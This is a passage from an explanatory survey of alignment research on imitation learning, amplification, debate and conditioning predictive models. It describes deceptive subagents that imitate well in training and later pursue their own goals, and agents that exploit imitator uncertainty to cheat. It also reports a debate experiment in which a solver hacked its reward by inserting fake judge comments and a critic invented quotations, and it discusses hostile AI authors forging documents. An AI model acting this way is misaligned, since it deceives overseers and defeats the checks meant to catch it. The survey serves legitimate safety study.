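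In the block example, Hugh might start by stacking the blocks in three seconds. Arthur cannot stack them that fast, so Eva learns to identify Hugh by his speed. Hugh therefore slows down to ten seconds. He never fails, so Eva can now identify Arthur by a collapsed pile, and Arthur can pass as Hugh only by stacking the blocks slowly. Once Arthur does so, Eva can only guess which of them stacked the blocks, and Arthur is doing the task.

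Christiano assumes that the game continues until one of the players can't improve. If that player is Eva, the training has worked. Hugh always succeeds, and Christiano assumes that Eva can learn to distinguish success from failure, so Arthur must be succeeding too. The training fails if Hugh can't find a successful method that looks like Arthur's, or if Arthur can't find any behaviour that looks like Hugh's.

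This method can teach Arthur only what is in what Christiano calls the "intersection" of Arthur's and Hugh's abilities. By his definition, the intersection can achieve a task X unless Eva can learn to divide the ways of achieving X into two sets, H and A, such that Hugh can't learn to achieve X by any method in A and Arthur can't learn to achieve it by any method in H. Suppose Hugh could only stack blocks in five seconds or less, and Arthur always needed more than seven. Eva could divide the methods at seven seconds, so the intersection couldn't stack blocks even though both players can. In Christiano's own example, Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, so their intersection can't move at all.

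Arthur's and Eva's rewards depend only on Eva's guesses, so neither training process searches for effective ways to stack blocks. Hugh is the only player who picks a method for its results. A correctness reward would favour any method that passes the check, including glue. In the game, using glue would let Eva identify Arthur if Hugh never used it and she could detect it. Christiano expects catastrophic actions to identify Arthur too, as long as Eva is intelligent enough to recognise them.

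The scheme is demanding for Hugh, who has to understand how Eva tells him apart from Arthur. In a video game, he might sometimes collect a star that Arthur can't learn to reach. If Eva learns that whoever collects a star is human, Arthur may keep trying to collect stars and score very little, even if it could match Hugh's score in other ways. Hugh can prevent this by not collecting stars, but he has to notice Eva's rule first. If Eva uses a simple weighted sum of features, he can read the weights. Otherwise he needs explanations from Eva, trial and error, or help from other AI systems. To save labour, Christiano would involve Hugh in only a few decisions and have Arthur treat every decision as one that might be checked.

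The intersection may also be much weaker than either player. Christiano would need another method to get from it to Arthur's full abilities, and he was unsure how often that would work. For written reasoning, meeting halfway might mean a mathematician spells out steps she would normally skip. Christiano suspected that researchers already do something like this, without calling it a method, when they choose tasks and demonstrations that existing systems can manage.

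### Whether a strong imitator could be dangerous

Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments that advanced imitators would threaten humanity. In most of them, a goal-seeking process forms inside the imitator and takes over its behaviour.

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that because people plan, a competent imitator of human decisions should learn some approximation of planning, which is unlikely to be exactly the human kind. As Cohen and Hutter reconstruct the worry, "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler rule than "accomplish X as a human would". An imitator biased toward simple explanations might therefore learn the simpler rule, and the optimal way to accomplish X could begin with taking control of everyone's resources.

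They reply that the training data rule this out. Nobody in the training text has ever pursued a goal by first taking over the world, and even a person who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper doesn't act that way. A predictor also has to explain the whole dataset, and an explanation in which people act like people almost everywhere but like perfect optimisers in a few contexts would be oddly complicated.

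Krueger has called a similar reply from Cohen a very good argument, but he isn't sure how decisive it is. A neural network might learn to plan in general before it learns the limits and habits of human planners, which would leave a dangerous period in between. Cohen and Hutter expect an advanced learning algorithm to correct a small error of this kind, because the corrected version fits the data better. That may well be true by the end of training, but it doesn't cover cases where somebody uses the model earlier.

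In a 2023 post, Yudkowsky argues that if a system can simulate a human who reasons from ends to means, it must contain the ability to reason that way. Cohen and Hutter accept this but deny that the ability is dangerous in itself. A planning subroutine takes a goal, a list of possible actions and a description of their effects, and returns a plan. It might work out which emails to send to get computers manufactured, but nothing gets built unless something sends the emails. The need to imitate human planning explains why the subroutine exists, but not why the rest of the system would carry out its plans against people.

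The argument that Cohen and Hutter discuss at greatest length adapts a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. Two networks could fit the training data equally well. One works out what a human would do. The other contains a "subagent" with its own goal. The subagent outputs good imitations during training so that training won't alter it, then pursues its goal once the system is in use.

Cohen and Hutter first object that the subagent must regard itself as part of a machine that will still exist after the next adjustment to the network, a belief that doesn't help it predict the next human action. They also doubt that it could survive training. The network must contain some part that predicts what the human would do, and during training the subagent only approves that part's output. A component that always approves could do the same job, and training would tend to put the subagent's parameters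 to better use. They admit that this is not a "knockdown argument", since it depends on how the network is built and gets more complicated when the two parts share parameters.

Yudkowsky thinks that a system trained on human thoughts becomes, in the limit, a powerful optimiser that figures out how to imitate them. He would be surprised if a system that had learned to predict people so well ended up thinking the way they do. Christiano thinks what matters most is whether imitators turn into such optimisers before or after they become superhuman. He saw existing language models as getting their planning from imitating people who plan, and treated each stronger model of that kind as weak evidence that the change would come later.

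The dispute remains theoretical because nobody has an imitator strong enough to settle it. Cohen and Hutter's argument seems strongest for a model that only predicts people in familiar situations. Many models that fit the training data equally well could behave differently in unfamiliar situations, and developers can't tell from the data which one they have.

Byrnes (2025) objects on different grounds in *Foom & Doom 2*, arguing that the dangerous systems of the future will not be like present ones. He credits imitation for much of the decent behaviour of language models, but expects more capable systems to learn continually in some other way. He has compared this to a Pac-Man player that begins by copying people who are kind to the ghosts, but would soon stop being kind once it started improving its score by reinforcement learning.

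### Adding a reward to an imperfect copy

Cohen and Hutter don't extend their reassurance to reinforcement learning, and their earlier paper with Bengio and colleagues, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), explains why adding a KL penalty may not justify doing so. The paper studies an agent that maximises a reward while the penalty keeps it close to an imitator of a trusted human. The penalty may fail because an agent close to the imitator isn't necessarily close to the human.

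Suppose the human never cheats, but the imitator was trained on too little data to rule out cheating and gives it a probability of one in 1,000. KL(human‖imitator) is only about 0.001 nats, so the imitator is excellent by the standard of prediction training. A new agent that behaves exactly like the imitator has a KL divergence of zero from it. But KL(agent‖human) is infinite, because the agent sometimes cheats, which the human never does.

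An imitator that cheats once in 1,000 attempts may be tolerable. But an agent rewarded for results has an incentive to cheat more often. The same slack that let the robot learn to stack slowly can also let an agent learn behaviour that nobody wants.

Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about the human and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Any hypothesis that fits the data has an altered version with an added instruction to switch to maximising the reward once some event E has happened. If E has never happened before, the two have made identical predictions, so past data cannot distinguish them. If the extra instruction takes 100 bits to write, the altered version has at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the original's weight.

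That probability is tiny, but the agent can wait for E and follow the altered hypothesis from then on with a total KL divergence of about 100 bits, or 69 nats. With DeepSeek-R1's β of 0.001, this would subtract about 0.07 from its reward. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. They compare it to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

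Real language models aren't ideal Bayesian imitators, so the researchers also used reinforcement learning on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model that had learned only to predict text. They found that the agent did exploit the base model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviours, and they describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. The experiment supports part of the argument, but it doesn't test the claim that strategies for getting nearly the highest possible reward are simple to describe.

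They suggest instead using an imitator that asks the human for help when it is uncertain, so that the agent avoids anything the human *might* not do. In theory, this stops the agent from exploiting the imitator's uncertainty. The ideal version requires too much computation to run, and when the paper appeared the researchers had no way to test an approximation of it.

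## Theory: amplification and debate as ways to join imitation with a reward

Christiano proposed training a model to imitate a person who has help from an AI system. Developers can repeat this process, so that each new model learns from a person assisted by the previous one. The models would still imitate imperfectly, so Christiano and others have also proposed rewarding them for giving answers the person prefers or for winning debates the person judges.

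### Imitating a human who consults the model

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, uses the name imitative amplification for the version without a reward. A human H answers a question Q with the help of a model M, and we write her answer as Amp(H, M)(Q). Training brings M's own answer closer to hers by lowering the loss

D(M(Q), Amp(H, M)(Q)),

where D is some measure of the distance between two texts. As M improves, H can do more with its help. That gives M something better to imitate, and the process repeats.

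Suppose H has time to compare only two holiday destinations, and a friend asks her which of eight is best. The first model, M₀, learned from people working alone, so it can also pick the better of two. H can choose among four with its help. She asks M₀ to pick between Alaska and Bali and between Crete and Denmark, then compares the two winners herself. A new model, M₁, learns to imitate her and can choose among four by itself. H now splits the eight destinations into two groups of four, asks M₁ for the best of each, and compares the winners. The next model, M₂, learns to imitate how H chose among the eight with M₁'s help.

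M₂'s answer stands in for seven human comparisons: one at the top, two at the level below and four at the bottom. No single person made all seven. By the tenth round, the model would choose among 2,048 destinations, and its answer would stand in for 2,047 comparisons.

If the process ran forever with a model that copied perfectly, it would converge to a model M that satisfies M = Amp(H, M). Christiano calls this limit HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". It amounts to a huge tree of people, each of whom answers one question and can pass smaller questions to the people below. Each step is one a person would take, but the whole tree could answer questions that no person could answer alone. In principle, imitation could therefore produce human-like reasoning and better-than-human answers without a reward for correctness. Hubinger notes that reaching the limit would take infinite data, an infinitely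 large model and infinite training time.

The equation M = Amp(H, M) doesn't guarantee good answers. If H just repeated M's answers, every model would satisfy it. The tree also contains H's mistakes. If she picks the better of two destinations 95% of the time, the best of eight wins all three of its comparisons 86% of the time, and the best of 2,048 wins all eleven only 57% of the time. Having three people vote on each comparison would raise that 57% to 92%, provided their mistakes are independent. But voting doesn't help with a misconception most people share. On the card puzzle, where 60% of people give the wrong answer, a vote of three people is wrong 65% of the time.

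Hubinger thinks a tree of carefully instructed people has a good chance of being safe, because developers control what the people in it do. Critics replied that human society is also made of people and often does things that no intelligent person would decide on alone. They also worried that a misleading argument could corrupt one person in the tree and spread to the others. Hubinger thinks the tree is more likely to be too weak than malign. It might fail, for example, on problems that need sudden insight and don't break down into smaller questions.

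### Rewarding the answer that the human picks

In another version of amplification, M writes two answers to a question and H picks the better one. Training then makes M more likely to write the kind of answer she picks. H still gets help from M while she decides. For example, to choose between Alaska and Bali, she might ask M whether a passport would arrive in time. Training also makes M more likely to answer that question with the kind of answer she would pick.

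Christiano moved towards this version, as did Ought, a non-profit organisation that studied how to split hard thinking into small tasks. His objections to mimicry apply more strongly to amplification, since he expects that no model will ever have the capacity to copy an assisted human exactly. A reward for being picked doesn't require an exact copy, and H would pick a slowly built stack of blocks over a fallen pile. Christiano saw one reason to avoid the reward: H may not understand enough of what M is doing to score it properly. He thought developers would have to solve that problem anyway, so he saw no real gain in imitation alone.

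William Saunders, who took part in the discussions about the change, also had doubts about pure imitation because many problems may be too hard to solve without searching for an answer that people would approve of. If H delegates such a search, the imitators below her in the tree have to carry it out, which brings back the risks of rewarding approval. He would still use imitation where possible and approval only where necessary.

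Hubinger distrusted the reward because he couldn't tell where it would lead. M₃ learns to please H when M₂ is helping her, M₂ learned to please H when M₁ was helping her, and so on down. Unlike HCH, which contains only people, this tree has a model between each person and the next, and each model has learned to win approval. An idea could sound compelling but prove useless when somebody tries it, which may take years.

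Training M on H's preferences can exaggerate a small bias in her judgement. Suppose a certain kind of wrong answer is persuasive enough that she prefers it to the right one 55% of the time. Whatever mix of the two M currently writes, the wrong answer is more likely to be picked, so continued training ends with M writing only the wrong answer. An imitator of H would give the wrong answer only as often as she does. Hubinger considered having H write her own answer first and score M's by how close it came, which in theory leads back to HCH. He doubted this would work in practice, because seeing M's answer could change how she scores it.

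### Two models arguing before a judge

Debate is meant to make H harder to fool. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe a zero-sum game in which two copies of a model state their answers to a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which copy gave the most true and useful information.

In their example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice answers that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind. A debater who drops a line of argument loses, so the debate follows only one path through the arguments they could have made. Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they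 say that only experiments can show where this holds.

They illustrate the method with counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100. There are 25, and she has wrongly included 91, which is 7 × 13. The judge can't count them all but can test whether a single number is prime. Alice also has to say how many primes there are up to 50. She correctly says 15, which commits her to 11 between 51 and 100, and Bob, her opponent, challenges that half. After at most seven such halvings they disagree about one number, and the judge finds that 91 isn't prime. A billion numbers would take 30 halvings.

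If the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge is a fast program that never errs, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge that checks one model's answer without an opposing debater can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment in which debaters revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

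In theory, amplification can solve the same class of problems as debate, and Christiano regards the two methods as very similar. In both, a human compares two answers with the help of answers to smaller questions. In amplification, M answers each smaller question the same way it answers the main one, whereas in debate each side answers in support of its own case.

Christiano thinks the main advantage of debate is that it selects which smaller questions to train on. An error deep in an amplification tree may never come up in training. If one comparison in the tree of 2,047 holiday comparisons is wrong, a question drawn at random has a one in 2,047 chance of hitting it. A debater who knows where the error is can lead the judge to it in at most ten steps. Irving and colleagues add that debate works well for choosing among many options. If Alice names anything but the best of the 2,048 destinations,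 Bob names a better one and wins, so two statements can replace eleven levels of amplification. They suggest that amplification could gain the same advantage if the model that asks the smaller questions were trained to expose inconsistencies in the answers.

Hubinger also had doubts about debate. A false claim may be easier to defend than a true one if it has fewer points to attack, and nobody knows what perfect play would look like when the moves are arbitrary text and the judge is human.

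### Hubinger's mixture of imitation and debate

Hubinger nevertheless tried to combine the benefits of both in *Synthesizing amplification and debate* (2020). If amplification needs a reward to guide its training, debate can supply one. His debaters are amplified models, meaning copies of H with access to M. Training goes as follows.

1. Draw a question Q and start an empty record of the debate.
2. Ask the amplified model for the next argument about Q. Add it to the record, along with enough information about how it arose for an opponent to inspect M's internal workings.
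3. Ask the amplified model whether that argument is a sufficient answer. If it isn't, go back to step 2 and let the other side speak.
4. Ask the amplified model whether the even-numbered arguments were more helpful than the odd-numbered ones. Its answer decides the winner.
5. Adjust M, using the reward for winning, the supervised loss and a penalty for catastrophic behaviour.

To save human effort, M can answer alone on some of these calls.

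The reward has opposite signs for the winner and the loser. The supervised loss is again the distance D, now between M's answer and the amplified model's answer to each question asked in the debate. For the penalty, the amplified model searches for situations in which M might do something catastrophic, then estimates how likely M is to do so. The penalty depends on that estimate. If M suggests Bali and loses the debate over the passport point, the reward discourages M from suggesting Bali, while the supervised loss moves M towards whatever H would have suggested with M's help.

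Hubinger lists three ways to combine the reward with the supervised loss. Developers can add the two with weights, which resembles the KL-penalised objective with an assisted human in place of the reference model. They can maximise the reward while keeping the supervised loss below a fixed level. Or they can include closeness to the amplified model in the reward. This last option could have a side effect, because reinforcement learning also rewards a model for the later effects of its actions. Hubinger has warned that an amplification model that takes those effects into account might give simpler and less useful answers to make the human consulting it easier to predict.

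The mixture can become either pure imitation or pure debate. If developers gradually lower the weight of the reward to zero, which Hubinger calls annealing, only imitation remains, and the ideal limit is HCH. If they lower the weight of the supervised loss instead, they end with debate. The stopping rule in step 3 can also leave M with only imitation, because no debate takes place when the amplified model accepts the first argument every time. Hubinger likes this rule because debates grow longer only where amplification is failing.

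One reader of the proposal pointed out that a weak M might never produce an argument that the amplified model accepts, so the debate might never stop. The reader also doubted that the reward would teach M to argue for opposite sides. If there is a right answer that convinces the judge, M may learn to give it at every turn.

### Advice that wins and advice that copies good play

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment at the time, raised a more basic objection. The case for debate assumes that both players are trying to win. In Hubinger's version, the arguments pass through a human who isn't trying to win, and M's best strategy may be to compensate for the human's habits.

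In Shah's example, a model, M, advises a person playing rock-paper-scissors. She dislikes paper, and when M recommends it, she plays rock instead a third of the time. To be unbeatable, she has to play each move a third of the time, so M has to recommend paper more than a third of the time.

| | Paper | Scissors | Rock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice that wins | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| What she then plays | 33% | 33% | 33% |
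| Advice that copies good play | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| What she then plays | 22% | 33% | 44% |

If M gives the even advice, an opponent who always plays paper wins 44% of the games and loses 33%. The reward therefore pushes M towards 50, 33 and 17, while the supervised loss pulls it towards what she actually plays.

The example gets worse when imitation repeats. Suppose M starts by recommending each move equally often, then learns to copy her play and recommends paper 22% of the time. She still plays paper less often than M recommends it, so the next copy recommends it 15% of the time, then 10%, and eventually never. HCH for this player is a tree of people who never play paper. M ends up recommending rock two thirds of the time and scissors one third, so an opponent who always plays paper wins twice as often as he loses.

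Hubinger replied that he mostly wanted the process to end in amplification, so he wasn't very worried if the debate had a different equilibrium. He also expected M and Amp(H, M) to become nearly the same in most cases, so developers who annealed towards debate would recover its usual equilibrium.

The example goes against that expectation. M and the assisted player agree only when M never recommends paper, and then both play badly. If developers anneal towards debate, nothing makes the two agree any more, and M settles on probabilities of 50, 33 and 17 percent. The assisted player does well with that advice, but M playing alone would be easy to beat, because an opponent who always chose scissors would win half the games and lose a sixth. Hubinger's expectation is more plausible for a human who passes on good arguments unchanged and corrects bad ones. Shah himself suggested that anyone developers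 trusted enough to use in amplification might be like that.

Ending in amplification also has a drawback. When Shah asked, Hubinger confirmed that the reward was there to correct the errors of a model that can't imitate perfectly. Annealing the reward to zero removes this correction at the end of training, so if M still can't copy H exactly, it may drift back to the closest available copy, however bad that is. Keeping some weight on the reward would prevent this, but then the process would no longer end in HCH. Hubinger has also suggested letting M pursue the reward as long as it stays within a fixed distance of HCH. Whether that is safe depends on the distance measure, because an imitator that sometimes cheats can still be very close to an honest human in KL divergence.

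### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Bob knew the mistake was in the upper half of the numbers when he challenged it. But suppose the range is so large that neither debater can count the primes. Alice can still announce a wrong total and split it into plausible parts. Bob may know the total is wrong, but he can only guess which half to challenge, and each guess halves his chance of reaching the mistake. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, call this the obfuscated arguments problem and note that it arose unplanned in earlier experiments.

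In the version of debate by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and Bob gives each one a probability. Alice must then pick a subclaim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If she has hidden a flaw that neither of them can find, she can't reliably tell which of his probabilities is wrong, so Bob wins. The researchers prove that an honest Bob can win on average using about as much computation as a dishonest Alice.

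This puts honest arguments at a disadvantage if they depend on precise probabilities. Bob can defeat a correct argument by giving slightly low probabilities to many subclaims, so Alice needs a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion still holds when those probabilities change slightly. An earlier version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which left an error in the main theorem. Three of its authors found and fixed the error.

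*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same class of problems with simpler rules. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, she must have lied about at least a sixth of the papers. Bob picks one at random from the two thirds she counts as support, which gives him at least a one in four chance (1/6 divided by 2/3) of picking a lie. If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 support the claim, a single lie could decide the matter, and Bob would have only a one in 50 chance of picking it. The rules therefore let him win outright by showing that her argument is too sensitive.

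The number ρ measures sensitivity, and is 4 when two thirds of the papers support the claim. If the debaters break each subclaim down further, through d levels, Bob needs a number of attempts proportional to ρᵈ to catch a lie. With three levels and 99 subclaims per claim, ρᵈ is 64, while checking everything would take 970,299 judgements. Honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does, whereas in prover-estimator debate the guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's.

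Li and colleagues also prove that no rules can do substantially better if they treat human judgement as a black box, meaning that the debaters can ask for verdicts but know nothing about how the judge reaches them. Written proofs fare badly under this limit because a single wrong step invalidates the whole proof. By the same arithmetic, ρ is 99 for a proof of 99 steps, and Bob gains nothing over checking every step unless he can see where the error is. The theory gives better results for conclusions that rest on many independent pieces of evidence.

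### Debate with real models and judges

The theorems assume a judge who gives the right verdict once the question is simple enough. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Their accuracy rose by 6.9% after they read a debate between AI systems and fell by 1.3% after consultancy, in which one system argues unopposed for one answer.

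Language models are less dependable as judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40% in one setting. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, although the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such differences. They tested five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on programming problems and visual puzzles. One copy of the debater proposed a solution, and a critic was free to agree or disagree with it. The judge's score averaged how well it identified right and wrong solutions. Compared with consultancy, debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and made no clear difference for the other two. Debate helped where the critic was better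 than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the three that benefited were also the most capable. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit seems to have come from a single critique.

These experiments measure judges and don't train the debaters. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, outlines a safety argument that relies on training, and Elasky and colleagues describe their result as testing only a prerequisite for it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), reports an experiment that trained the debaters. A model of the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash solved competition-style mathematics problems and received a reward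 for convincing a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, that its answers were right. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was the share of the judge's votes that the solver lost.

Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by inserting fake comments from the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed about as accurate as before, and the solver kept most of its gains. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model that Kenton and colleagues rewarded using the answer key. Avoiding the later collapse probably matters more than the small two-point improvement at the peak, because developers who have no answer key can't tell when to stop training.

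One of the critic's prompts included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, but the reward overrode this, and late in training the critic rarely conceded. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to cap critiques at 150 words or fewer, and they think that fooling the judge is the default outcome without some such restriction. When they weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations from the solver's work. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy in that case, but not in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, where the debaters were not trained.

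The judge's verdict depended only on whether the final answer was right, which made judging harder than it should be in theory. A judge that found a mistake in a solution still had to solve the problem, because the answer might be right anyway. The reward didn't favour arguments that a person would make. Hubinger's supervised loss would have discouraged invented quotations, as long as an assisted human wouldn't write them, but Kenton and colleagues trained their debaters without any such term.

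## Theory: what a predictor does when humans would be wrong

Amplification and debate both depend on a person who can tell a good answer from a bad one, at least when the question is small enough. Christiano has worried that when people can't make that judgment, a model trained on human answers may learn to say what a human would say, even where it has the information to give a better answer. Conditioning on the correct answer removes that incentive. But when hardly anyone could have answered correctly, the most likely author of a correct answer may be a machine, and the model may then stop reasoning like a person.

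### Human answers and true answers

Suppose a model is given several days of video and then answers questions about what will happen next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. Its developers train it on people's answers about that later period. In Christiano's account, two very different models could fit these answers. One, a translator, predicts what will happen and puts it into words. The other, a mimic, also predicts what the people writing the training answers will believe, and reports that belief instead.

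The translator and the mimic give the same answers except where people would be wrong. Suppose someone breaks into a data centre and erases every trace of the visit from the surveillance logs. A person who checked the logs would say that no one had entered. The translator reports the break-in. The mimic also represents the break-in internally, but it gives the person's answer, that no one entered.

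Christiano gives two reasons why training might produce the mimic. First, the mimic may be simpler. For illustration, he supposes that a good model of the world takes a trillion bits to specify and the rules for translating it into English take another 10,000. But the world model already includes English speakers, so the mimic needs only about 1,000 more bits to look up what they would write. Second, the mimic fits the training data better because it reproduces the data's mistakes. With enough data, even a small advantage in fit is enough to make training favor the mimic.

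His proposed solution has three steps. The first is to attach both a translator and a mimic to one world model, then fill in the model's description of people on the condition that the two agree on a set of questions that people answer correctly. Most possible descriptions of people would have them misusing English, so the condition rules out nearly all of them. Christiano estimates that this offsets the 10,000 bits the translator adds, so specifying the pair takes no more bits than specifying the mimic alone.

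Next, the developers add questions that people get wrong but a more careful process gets right, perhaps by using extra cameras, several witnesses or help from AI systems. The simple mimic fails on these. A mimic of the careful process would pass, but Christiano hopes it would take about 1,000 bits more than the translator does after the first step. Finally, the developers compare pairs of answers and train only on pairs where they are confident that one answer is better. This is meant to avoid penalising a true answer because people mistakenly reject it.

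Christiano thought it unlikely that many of the specifics would hold up. The first step only removes a disadvantage, and he noted that a network might meet the condition in an unintended way, for example by building a copy of the translator into its model of the world. The last step is also difficult for the developers. In the data centre, they would have to take seriously a claim that someone had altered the logs they were reading.

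### Who would have written the right answer?

A model that predicts text also has to predict who is writing it, and conditioning on a correct answer gives it evidence about the writer. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 the players were most likely exceptional humans, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game had almost certainly come from a machine.

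Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Let a be the share of text that AI systems wrote, and let s_AI and s_human be the chances that an AI author and a human author answer the question correctly. Then

P(AI author | right answer) = a s_AI / [a s_AI + (1 − a) s_human].

The figures below are hypothetical.

| | Hard question | Ordinary question |
|---|---|---|
| Share of text written by AI | 1% | 1% |
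| Chance that a human is right | 1 in 10,000 | 60% |
| Chance that an AI is right | 1 in 2 | 90% |
| Chance that an AI wrote a given right answer | 98% | 1.5% |

Conditioning works as intended on the ordinary question, where nearly all the reasoning that remains is human. On the hard question, the model would mostly write what it expects an AI system to write. The earlier result measured how far conditioning on rare successes moves the model from its original distribution, but it did not cover this change in the kind of author the model imitates.

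If AI systems write 1% of the text and are right half the time, a correct answer is more likely to come from an AI than a human when fewer than one person in 198 would get it right. If the AI share rises to 10%, the threshold becomes one person in 18. Hubinger and colleagues expect the problem to get worse for both reasons in the formula, since AI systems will write more of the internet and write it better.

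A machine author matters less when an independent check confirms the answer, although the trace may no longer be one that a person would write or could follow. Hubinger and colleagues are more concerned with tasks that have no such check, mainly a request for a full solution to the problem of making AI systems safe. Developers can condition on observations, such as a document that claims to contain the solution and has expert endorsements, but they can't condition on the solution being real. A hostile AI system could write a false solution to manipulate readers, and a predictor might assign the highest probability to that origin for such a document.

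For this to be dangerous, the predictor only has to give some probability to hostile AI systems and have some idea of what they would do. It doesn't need to be superhuman or to have seen examples of such a system's writing. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher trying to act exactly as a hostile superintelligence would. His advice would be unsafe to trust even though he is only human.

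They also report a small example with a version of GPT-3.5. They gave it the title "The future of AI", let it write an article, and then had it complete a sentence about the author. It completed the sentence by attributing the article to an AI writer. When they put the same sentence before the article, it named the author as Sophia. One explanation is that the model detected that its own text was machine-written. But it had received further training after learning to predict text, which may have made it more likely to call itself an AI. The same prompts also gave different outputs when they tried again later.

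### Remedies for the AI author

The simplest remedy is to make less demanding requests. If one person in ten could write the answer, and the other figures for the hard question stay the same, the chance of an AI author falls from 98% to about 5%. Hubinger and colleagues suggest preparing a list of increasingly demanding requests and stopping when the answers no longer improve, because a request beyond the model's ability adds risk without improving the answer. But developers often want help with questions that almost nobody can answer. Careful conditioning might raise the limit from what a typical person could do to what the best imaginable group of people could. Hubinger and colleagues don't think any of their remedies would work beyond that.

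Developers could also try to remove AI-written text from the training data. By the formula, a filter that caught 99% of it would still leave a 34% chance of an AI author on the hard question. The filter is supposed to train the model to predict that AI text never reaches its training data, and any AI text the filter misses is evidence against that. Even a perfect filter might fail if the model predicted that a hostile AI could persuade people to write what it wanted.

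Training only on text from before AI systems wrote much has a similar aim but discards all the newer data. Developers could instead keep that data and ask about an imaginary past, such as one with a nuclear war in 2020. But the newer data would contain a lot of evidence that no such war happened, so the model might treat the request as fiction or infer that something had tampered with the record.

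Hubinger and colleagues also consider describing a world in which powerful AI is unlikely, because a disaster has destroyed computer chip factories, or because a nuclear war has set civilisation back but left enough safety researchers alive to continue their work. This can't reduce the probability of a hostile AI below the model's estimate of the chance that one already exists. Suppose that estimate is one in 10,000, and such an AI could fake any document the developers might condition on. If the chance of people producing the document is one in a million, the model should be 99% sure it is fake. Adding an unlikely disaster to the description makes the human explanation even less likely.

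Another suggestion is to split a large research problem into pieces that people might plausibly solve, and have the model predict many researchers, each working for a short time. But if each run has an independent 1% chance of a hostile author, 100 runs have a 63% chance of including at least one. The risk doesn't build up like this if the runs are so similar that either all or none have a hostile author.

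The runs also have to stay separate. If the developers paste one run's results into the next, the model's predictions have to account for a year of research that appeared overnight. This is a problem for amplification, where the person works with answers from the previous model. An AI system has then partly written the answers used for training, so *a* rises with every round. Hubinger and colleagues think the problem might be solvable for some versions of amplification, but they are pessimistic overall.

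In two of their suggestions, Hubinger and colleagues accept that the author of the predicted text may be an AI. In one, developers would describe a world in which the major laboratories build AI by a safer method, so that any AI author would probably be well intentioned. But developers would have to know which method is safer, and if they did, they could perhaps use it themselves. Hubinger and colleagues regard this suggestion mainly as a precaution to combine with other remedies.

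Developers could instead accept only proofs that a machine can check. Hubinger and colleagues object that almost nothing people want from a powerful AI can be expressed as such a proof, and that a hostile author might exploit a fault in the checker or influence anyone who reads the output. The suggestion looks better for pure mathematics, where proof assistants already check proofs, but it does nothing to keep the reasoning human.

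### Whether a network reasons like this

So far we have treated the model as though it held beliefs about authors and updated them by Bayes' rule. Hubinger and colleagues similarly describe a predictor as having internal states that represent parts of the world, and as inferring from a piece of text which states of the world were most likely to have produced it. A commenter on their work called this an extremely strong claim and did not expect it to be true. Hubinger and colleagues replied that they didn't expect a network to contain a literal Bayesian model or perform literal inference of this kind, and that they meant both as aids to thinking about how a predictor might work.

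The reply is reasonable, but it leaves open how far a real network's behaviour would follow the formula. *Conditioning Predictive Models* later lists nine things that a language model might be, including a predictor of the world, a deceptive agent and a loose collection of heuristics. It sets the heuristics aside because it focuses on models that can match or exceed people on many cognitive tasks, and predicting people that well, in its view, requires some optimisation. The paper is still quite uncertain about how a model gets from its picture of the world to its predictions, and expects an answer only from examining the insides of networks.

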